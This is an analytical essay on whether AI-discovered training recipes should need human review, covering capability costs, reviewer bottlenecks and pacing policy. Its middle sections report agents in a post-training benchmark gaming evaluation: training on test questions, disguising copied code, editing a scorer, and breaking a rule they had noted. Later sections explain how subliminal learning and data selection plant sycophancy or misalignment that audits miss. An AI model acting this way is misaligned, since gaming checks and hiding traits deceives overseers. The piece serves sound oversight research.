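Nine months is probably too high for these two components. The classifier's multiplier was measured against one set of hand-written rules, and a search might find a better readable filter. Gains from separate improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested one at a time, the total gain was 7.9-fold, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold. But nobody has measured how much a learned update rule like DeepMind's would improve the post-training of language models, so the list may be missing a component with a large gain.

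### One-off and compounding losses

All these figures describe a one-off loss, where a developer falls behind by a fixed amount and then progresses at the old pace. A developer who is 4.6 months behind this year will still be 4.6 months behind in five years. A compounding loss slows the pace of progress, so the gap widens with time.

Suppose the efficiency of training methods grows sixfold a year without a review requirement and fourfold with one. After two years, the unrestricted developer's methods are 36 times as efficient as at the start and the restricted developer's are 16 times as efficient, a ratio of 2.25. After five years, the ratio is 7.6. The restricted developer falls about 2.7 months further behind every year.

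The bitter-lesson objection works only if losses compound in this way. The objection is that the rule would make developers give up the gains expected from AI-driven research, but a developer who reaches every milestone a few months late still gets nearly all of them. Sutton's argument is also about the long run.

Giving up a single unreadable component, however good, would not cause a compounding loss. For annual growth to fall from sixfold to fourfold, AI systems would have to find new unreadable components every year that together add another 1.5-fold advantage over anything readable. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add instead of multiplying, that is about 23 percent of each year's progress.

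Readable substitutes could also stop the gap from widening. Lu and colleagues turned the learned penalty LPO into a formula that worked about as well. If researchers could do this for every new component within a year, the restricted developer would lack only the latest year's unreadable gains. With a 1.5-fold advantage each year, the loss would level off at about 2.7 months. The loss therefore compounds only if new unreadable components keep appearing and researchers keep failing to find readable equivalents.

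### Could people read the ideas behind past gains?

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a period in which Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 1.5, and all of them together reduced it by a factor of less than 10.

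Two changes had much larger effects, which grew with the amount of computation. One was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computation of a large training run in 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from the switch to an early form of Transformer. The other change, a better way of dividing computation between a larger model and more text, gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

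People can read both. The core of the Transformer is the attention formula

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. These lists form the rows of Q, K and V, and d is the length of a query. The formula compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The full architecture has more parts, but an engineer can read a working version in an hour or two.

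In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that the number of parameters and the number of training tokens should instead grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times more computation should use about ten times more of each. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model used to demonstrate it. The team fitted the rule to the results of many training runs, so it came largely from search, but it is highly readable because it can be stated in one sentence.

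A review rule in force since 2012 would therefore have reduced capability only slightly if it had required only that reviewers could read the recipe. It might have reduced capability more if reviewers had demanded an explanation of why the recipe worked, because nobody could have derived the Transformer's 352-fold advantage from its formula, and small tests did not reveal it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an invention of this kind can look modest, or even harmful, until someone tries it at scale.

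This history is a limited guide to the future, partly because humans did the research, and they mostly propose things they can read. Learned optimizers existed for part of the period and failed to displace readable ones, but AI systems may be better at building such components than people were.

Second, Gundlach and colleagues did not test data selection, the part of a recipe where unreadable components look most promising. Their reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and better data could explain part of the gap. They note that most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although DCLM-Baseline's creators reported a tenfold gain. Their experiments also used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation.

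### Algorithms, computation and feedback

Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Even some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments run on it.

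If Kaplan is right, a rule that restricts algorithms could lose more capability than it would if progress came mainly from bigger training runs. A developer can make up for a missing component with extra computation, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training budgets for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Combined with sixfold annual growth in efficiency, this would cut the delay from losing a component that doubles efficiency from 4.6 months to 2.6. A developer whose training runs are hardly growing would still face a delay of close to 4.6 months.

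Kaplan's data also show why pre-training experiments give an incomplete estimate of how much capability a review requirement would remove. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses them to illustrate how much reinforcement learning can add. A rule that excluded an important component of post-training could therefore substantially reduce capability even if it did not affect pre-training. He does not say which algorithms produced the gains, so outsiders cannot tell whether a person could read those algorithms.

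AI-driven research could also make a small setback more serious through feedback. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, as IT之家 reports. Davidson describes the condition for such a process to sustain itself using the ratio

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

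Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms let the same chips do more of it. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

Davidson accepts that inventions like the Transformer make past estimates of r too high, because their benefits grew as computation increased. In an example with invented numbers, a company's new methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.3 at this year's larger scale, but only 2.5 at last year's. He expects the correction to be small because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months.

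The faster progress becomes, the more a developer should worry about waiting for reviewers, and the less about losing any single component. If efficiency grew 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, giving up a component that doubles efficiency would set a developer back 2.3 months instead of 4.6. But a two-month delay, whatever its cause, would leave the developer's methods 1.8 times less efficient than its rival's, compared with 1.35 times at the slower pace. The exception is a component whose absence slows the research itself, because that delays every later improvement.

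### Waiting for reviewers

Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers, describes how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a share q of the work stays at the old speed and the rest runs s times as fast, the whole runs

1 / (q + (1 − q)/s)

times as fast. Take a project that needs 100 hours, 10 of them for human review. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the other 90 hours shrink to 9, and the project takes 19 hours. It runs 5.3 times as fast, not ten times, and review now takes up more than half of the time. Speeding up the other work a hundredfold gives only a 9.2-fold improvement, and no amount of AI can push it past ten. Twice as many reviewers, if they can split the reading, would cut review to 5 hours and raise the 5.3 to 7.1.

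That difference could considerably affect the pace of progress. Cotra estimated that AI would have to make researchers' work about ten times as fast to double the speed at which Anthropic's models improve, and METR found roughly that acceleration at Anthropic. A company held to a speedup of 5.3 times would lose part of that acceleration.

Anthropic reports that "human code review has become a new bottleneck" there already. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. In the second quarter, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read them. According to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), daily code per engineer in the third quarter was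 over 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need four hours to read eight times as much, and more than 22 hours to read 45 times as much.

Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer that checks every proposed change before it is merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. The tool reduces the work of human reviewers, but a strict review rule would still require a person to read the recipe.

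A recipe is much smaller than a company's codebase. Most of the code at an AI company runs products, internal tools and failed experiments, and a reviewer of the next recipe could ignore nearly all of it. Reviewing the optimizer settings for K2-Horizon would take an afternoon. A 300,000-line data pipeline would take 1,000 hours, but 20 reviewers could finish in little more than a week. Next time, they would need to read only the changes. The reviewers would also need to discuss how the parts interact, which is harder to divide among 20 people.

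How much capability a review sacrifices depends on what the developer does in the meantime. Suppose a company trains a new model every 120 days and each review takes 14 days. If all research stops during the review, each cycle takes 134 days, and the efficiency of the company's methods grows about fivefold a year instead of sixfold. This loss compounds, so after two years the methods are 1.45 times less efficient than they would have been. If research continues during the review, each model arrives 14 days late, and the loss is a one-off factor of 1.07.

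The loss would also compound if the review queue kept growing. If agents submit 100 changes a week and reviewers can read 90, the backlog after a year is 520 changes, or nearly six weeks of reading. To avoid this, the company must hire more reviewers or submit fewer changes. Submitting fewer should not be hard for a recipe, because nobody needs to review the failures, and only 45 of the 1,197 trials by Ning and colleagues' agents improved on the best result up to that point.

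Forecasts for a related policy show the same contrast between stopping research and letting it continue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has begun with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

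Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Policy | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

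These are medians of wide distributions, and the 60-to-90-day estimate assumes that the policy starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delay grows between the two milestones because each held-back model would have helped build the next. In the same forecasting model, postponing one pre-training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's researchers and agents keep working with the best models they have. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

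A review requirement is more like the postponed training run than the waiting period, because agents could keep improving the next recipe while people read the current one. But it would apply to every run, so its effect would be larger than that of one postponement. It would also be harder to fit around the kind of post-training Athanor's agents did, where research and training are the same process and waiting for approval partway through stops both.

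### Does the loss count against the rule?

The loss matters most if competitors do not follow the rule. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless one. A one-off loss of 2.7 months leaves the careful developer in front, but a compounding loss of 2.7 months a year would use up the lead in a little over two years. After that, the most capable models would come from recipes that no human had to read, so the rule would have reduced oversight where it was most needed. Anthropic warns more generally that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

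But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead on safety by leading on capability pushes other companies to race as well. The companies that would lose from a slowdown also have an interest in how large the danger from rivals appears. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed how to pace it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

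Supporters of a review rule can accept that it slows developers down and still think it justified. A developer can recover from a delay of several months, but perhaps not from a successor it does not understand and cannot control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that even an extra year or two for alignment research before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. If a year's delay is justified for that purpose, a few months for human oversight of recipes seems reasonable. Kaplan likewise says that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

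The comparison is not quite fair, because Amodei's extra year would go to safety research, while a developer who gives up a learned data filter gets only a recipe that people can read. The examples of Lion and Muon showed that people can read a component without being able to predict its effects. Losing some capability is therefore reasonable only if reviewers would catch serious flaws that tests of the trained model would miss. Nobody seems to have measured how often they would, and this weakens the case for the rule more than any uncertainty about compute multipliers does.

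People who want slower progress anyway would see the lost capability as a benefit. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three things that safe development depends on, including the ability to restrain AI development when safety requires it. Lifland goes further than Amodei and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. People with such views could accept the bitter-lesson objection that a review requirement would greatly reduce capability, and support the requirement for that reason.

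A review requirement would still be an odd way to slow AI down. The size of the slowdown would depend on how many of the best components turn out to be unreadable, which nobody can know in advance. If good readable recipes kept appearing, there would be hardly any slowdown. It would also be easy to undo, since a developer who had privately tested an unreadable component worth a factor of two could regain 4.6 months by dropping the rule. A waiting period or a cap on research computation would let a government choose the delay directly. Even these are far from settled policy, and Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

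Many of these difficulties would shrink if the rule applied to every leading developer, because all of them would give up the same components and none would lose its position by complying. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who is in front. A common review rule would require much less than a pause, and would presumably be easier to agree on if the loss is one-off. A developer who secretly used a component worth 1.1 would then gain 19 days, which would hardly justify the risk of getting caught. If the loss compounds, the gain from cheating would grow every year.

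Compliance with a review requirement would be hard to verify. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and they become easier to hide as they need less computation. After Anthropic published its training figures, backslashN (2026) worried in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters might already be failing. Another user replied that the figures cover most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more computation. Monitoring a cluster from outside can show how much computation a developer uses, but not whether anyone has read the training recipe. Checking that would require inspectors inside the company. Amodei has committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, who would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models.

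The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This is closer to a speed limit than a review requirement, and an American law could not bind every foreign developer. Most of the act's measures would also take 18 months to start. At sixfold annual growth, training methods would be nearly 15 times as efficient by then, so a run that needs a large, conspicuous cluster today might fit on one that inspectors would overlook.

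## Reviewing the objective and the search instead of the result

If humans reviewed how a search works instead of what it produces, a developer could keep the components that nobody can read. Reviewers would approve the meta-objective (the score the search optimizes), the range of allowed candidates, and the evaluator (the program that computes the score). They would also read the record of trials. The search could then produce a recipe of any form.

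This arrangement fits Sutton's advice that people should build the methods of discovery and leave the discoveries to computation. Calian and colleagues describe DataRater similarly, with people specifying what they want at the end of training, such as a low loss on certain text, and the system learning to choose data that achieves it. Approval would mostly come before the search, so research would not have to stop while someone read the result. But a reviewer who narrows the range of candidates puts human structure back into the search, and a range narrow enough to feel safe may contain only variants of known methods.

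### One data selector, from approval to testing

If a developer wants a learned rater like DataRater to choose pre-training text, the reviewer has to approve the held-out text that defines the rater's objective before its training starts. This choice has a large effect. When Calian and colleagues used conversations that people had curated as the held-out text in a side experiment on instruction data, the rater came to strongly favour forums, the question-and-answer site Quora and podcasts. They warn that someone could amplify bias by accident or choose a harmful objective on purpose. Before release, they recommend auditing "the meta-objective (and the resulting data)", which means reviewing the data as well as the objective.

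The reviewer also approves what the rater can do. The rater might be allowed to read a passage and output one number, but not to rewrite the passage. The evaluator must be out of reach of any AI agent working on the rater. Ning and colleagues did this in their image-classification task, where a separate script timed each run so a recipe could not report a false time.

While the rater is learning, the reviewer can plant passages whose correct rating is already known. Calian and colleagues did something similar when they mixed clean text with copies in which they had replaced a known share of the tokens at random. As training went on, the weights the rater gave to the text tracked the amount of corruption more closely. A reviewer could add accurate medical advice in Swahili, for example, and stop the run if the rater scored it as low as spam.

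Reading the whole record of trials is harder. Ning and colleagues' ten specialist agents completed about 18 trials an hour, so a person reviewing them all would have just over three minutes for each, day and night. The reviewer would have to focus on the few trials that changed the recipe and sample the rest.

The developer then trains one small model on the selected text and another on a random sample of the same size, and compares them on tests that were not part of the objective. This is necessary because a filter can improve the targeted scores and worsen others. The Apple researchers' filter raised scores on the ten benchmarks it targeted but lowered them on 39 others. The review would probably take a small team a few weeks, whereas reading ten billion decisions would take centuries.

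### Searches find the flaws in a score

According to the usual statement of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This is partly due to luck. If 1,000 recipes are equally good but random error moves each measured score by about one point, the highest-scoring one will look about 3.2 points better than average. This false gain can be detected with a fresh test.

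A fresh test may not expose a flaw in the score itself. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 gets a top score by exploiting such a flaw. A researcher who tries 100 candidates has about a 1 percent chance of finding one. A search through 200,000 programs, like the searches that led to Lion, will almost certainly find one and keep it as the winner. An evaluator that was good enough for human research may therefore be inadequate for an automated search.

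AI agents can also look for flaws deliberately. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in the ten-hour post-training task that Yu and colleagues later used to test their procedures. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model. A language model inspected each run's code and data, and any run it flagged for cheating received the untrained model's score. In an extended set of runs, it raised 23 flags for using test material, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score, received 12 of them in 84 runs.

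Some agents trained their models directly on the test questions. Others studied which questions their model had got wrong and wrote training examples to match, or used public datasets that already contained versions of the test problems. One agent renamed the functions in copied programming problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Another gave up on training and submitted a finished model that someone else had made. The agents generally knew the rules. One noted that it was not allowed to use a commercial AI service to write training data, then did so four and a half hours later, probably because the instruction was no longer in the text it could see.

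Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents are better at finding loopholes. The evidence for a trend is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and received no flags. Newer agents score higher. On one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 36.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 44.8 for the official post-trained version. These newer agents may cheat more or less often than the ones Rank and colleagues tested.

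A reviewer who had approved only the objective would have seen nothing wrong, because raising a test score is a reasonable goal. Protecting the evaluator would have helped with an earlier version of the benchmark, where one agent edited the scoring program, but it does not stop an agent from training on the test questions. Most of the cheating was visible in the code, sometimes in comments that described the copying. The record of trials was therefore the most useful thing to inspect, at least while agents left such plain evidence in it.

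### A short objective can refer to something very long

DataRater's objective, lowering the loss on held-out text, fits in one sentence. Training the rater took 8,000 updates, and each update measured the loss on 128 held-out passages for each of eight inner models. That comes to about a million passages per inner model. A reviewer who approves the objective is also approving those passages, but can read only a small sample of them.

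An objective can also refer to a model. Logit-linear selection, a method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, starts from an existing dataset in which each prompt p has a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻. It gives each pair the score

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the probability that a scoring model assigns to a reply, and s is an instruction placed before the prompt. If the preferred reply is twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction, and three times as likely with it, w is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The developer keeps the pairs with the highest w.

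In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from a public dataset. They instructed the scoring model to be extremely sycophantic for one selection and evil for another, then trained five models on each selection. All five became more sycophantic or more misaligned than models trained on a random selection, even though four were unrelated to the scoring model. The chosen pairs generally look unconnected to the instruction.

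Lecture notes from MIT explain the effect as many weak correlations adding up. Suppose each selected pair pushes a model towards sycophancy by 0.03 on average, while random variation between pairs has a standard deviation of 1. Nobody could notice a push that small in a single pair. But over 25,000 pairs, the pushes add up to 750, while the random variation partly cancels out, so its total has a standard deviation of only about 158.

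In this case, reviewing the objective works much better than reading the data, because anyone who saw the instruction would reject the selection immediately. But a developer, or an AI agent, could train the preference into the scoring model instead of writing it as an instruction. The objective would then be to keep the pairs that the new scoring model favours more strongly than the old one. That objective sounds harmless, so a reviewer would have to investigate the scoring model to find the problem.

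### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, raise the same difficulty for people who read the recipe itself. In their standard design, researchers give a teacher model a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each conversation, telling it to love a certain animal. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student, a copy of the same base model, on the numbers alone, without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues also found that misaligned behaviour could pass between models this way.

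Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. When they updated all of the student's parameters, it named the cat 3 percent of the time. When they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can change each of the model's matrices in only one direction, it named the cat 87 percent of the time. Such limits normally keep a model close to its original behaviour, so one might expect them to weaken the effect. A reviewer could read both recipes in full, find only routine differences in settings, and have no reason to prefer either.

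The effect can also be hard to find in a trained model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the model's default system prompt in both training and testing, as many as 50.4 percent of the student's answers mentioned a wolf. With no system prompt in testing, 12.9 percent did, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. Nief and colleagues conclude that the whole phenomenon is a fragile by-product of low-rank adapters. That now looks too strong, because Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can also transfer the trait with far more data, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer without adapters in a small model.

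### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that teacher and student have a special relationship when they start from the same parameters. An approximation that Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, uses makes the reason fairly easy to see. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J measure how sensitive the model's output on some input is to each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. A student that learns to match the teacher's output takes a first step d in the direction

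d = Jᵀ(JΔ)

Multiplying this step by the teacher's change gives

Δ · d = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The first step therefore never takes the student away from the teacher overall, whatever the input is about. Suppose there are two parameters, with J = (1, 2) and Δ = (3, −1). Then JΔ is 1 and d is (1, 2). The student moves its second parameter the wrong way, but Δ · d is 3 − 2 = 1, so its step still has a component in the teacher's direction. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different starting point, because its sensitivities are different.

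This argument covers one small step towards a teacher whose parameters were changed by training. In most later experiments, the teacher's trait came from a system prompt instead, and researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Experiments nevertheless support the view that a shared base model matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, in both directions. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that loved cats chose the cat 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before training. Preferences for dogs and tigers did not transfer reliably either.

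Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects. They trained students with many settings and compared each with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and how large the increase was for those students. Most of the models belong to the Pythia family and have 160 million parameters.

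| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

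A shared base is therefore not necessary, but transfer is much stronger with one, which affects where a reviewer of a successor model should look. Pre-training a new model from random parameters on its predecessor's writing falls in one of the lower rows. Post-training is often much closer to the top row, because developers often train a model on answers from another version of the same base model. The Athanor agents did so in their last stage, when they trained a model on its own answers. Logit-linear selection is an exception, since its effects carried over to unrelated models.

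Even choosing what to leave out of the training data can transmit a preference. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) reports this effect without a teacher model. Long and Paulo generated lists of truly random numbers and estimated how training on each number would affect a model's favourite animal. They then trained the model on the same lists but skipped selected numbers, and its stated favourite changed, although every remaining number was random. The results are preliminary, and the numbers that work differ between models. But the experiment is relevant to data selectors, which also work by leaving items out.

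### What a reader can and cannot find

A reviewer who read all 25,800 of Feng and colleagues' examples would find only numbers. Cloud and colleagues showed that language models cannot infer the animal by inspecting such data either. How often each number appears can be enough to carry part of the signal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only their overall frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in Pythia models.

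Better tools can recover some of what readers miss. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt s that makes the original model most likely to have produced the dataset:

min over s of E[ −log p(y | x, s) ]

Here x is a request in the dataset and y is the teacher's answer. In theory, the teacher's actual prompt gives the lowest value. Since nobody can try every possible prompt, the researchers' method, SALVE, first fits a block of numbers that takes the place of a prompt, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that best explain the data. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Prompts that GPT-5.4-mini proposed after seeing examples and scores never did. For almost all of the models, SALVE also found signs of sycophancy or misalignment in the preference data the researchers had selected. It was much less reliable when the researchers had given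 the teacher its trait by altering its internal activity instead of prompting it.

Madl is more pessimistic about such checks. In a small network for recognizing digits, comparing the student's first training step with the teacher's change predicted very well how much would transfer. In language models, none of the checks he tried before training was reliable for the traits he tested. He also removed a named company from what the student learned to predict, but the student's probability of naming that company still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times as high as before. When he removed the words that mark agreement and correction, the student still acquired about 63 percent of the teacher's tendency toward sycophancy, and four audits failed to detect it in two model families. So an audit that suits one kind of trait can give false reassurance about another.

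These results weaken the case for reading a recipe and for reviewing its objective. A reviewer could read in the recipe that the student trains on lists of numbers, and see that the objective is to predict them accurately, without suspecting anything about cats, let alone anything dangerous. A record of where the data came from helps. A reviewer who knows that a model with a suspicious history wrote or selected the training data can reject it without knowing how the trait is passed on. The review rule would need to require that record explicitly, because a recipe can be readable without it.

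### Why a 17-million-line proof is easier to approve

In mathematics, people can safely accept a result that nobody has read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without sleep. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the two communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks.

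In such a case, people still have to make sure that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, and they have to trust the small program that checks each step. They review the objective and the evaluator and can ignore the form of the result. This works because a proof that passes the checker achieves exactly what the mathematicians wanted, whether Claude found it through insight or by trying a huge number of dead ends.

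No such checker exists for the values of a trained model. Nobody can yet write "this model will not deceive its users" as a precise statement about billions of parameters, and no program could prove it if they did. Developers test the model on a limited number of inputs. A low loss on held-out text or a high benchmark score is evidence of something they want, but a model can have both and still be sycophantic. The comparison with mathematics fits better when a component has a complete specification. For example, if an agent rewrites training code to run faster, developers can check the new code's results against those of the slower original.

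### Review as an addition to testing

Supporters of review can reply that it only has to catch some of the flaws that testing would miss, since developers will test the finished model anyway. Suppose tests miss 20 percent of serious flaws and review misses 70 percent. If the two fail independently, only 14 percent of flaws escape both, so even this weak review catches 30 percent of the flaws that testing misses. But review adds nothing if it also misses every flaw that testing misses.

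Subliminal traits show how the failures could overlap, because they are hard to see in the data and easy to miss in the model. Feng and colleagues found that many students, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, answered "Qwen", the model's own name, but mentioned the teacher's animal in ordinary stories. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait instead, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's trait, so a test for the original trait may find little. Transfer is also hard to predict from the task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight further kinds of fine-tuning. In one, text summarization, a preference for whales almost always passed to the student, but a preference for giraffes never did.

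But review can improve the tests. If reviewers learn which model produced the training data, testers can look for that model's known faults, use the same system prompt as in training, and ask open-ended questions as well as direct ones. They can also run a tool like SALVE on the data before training. All four of Madl's audits missed sycophancy. For traits like this, he recommends controlling where the teacher and its data come from, which testers cannot learn by questioning the finished model.
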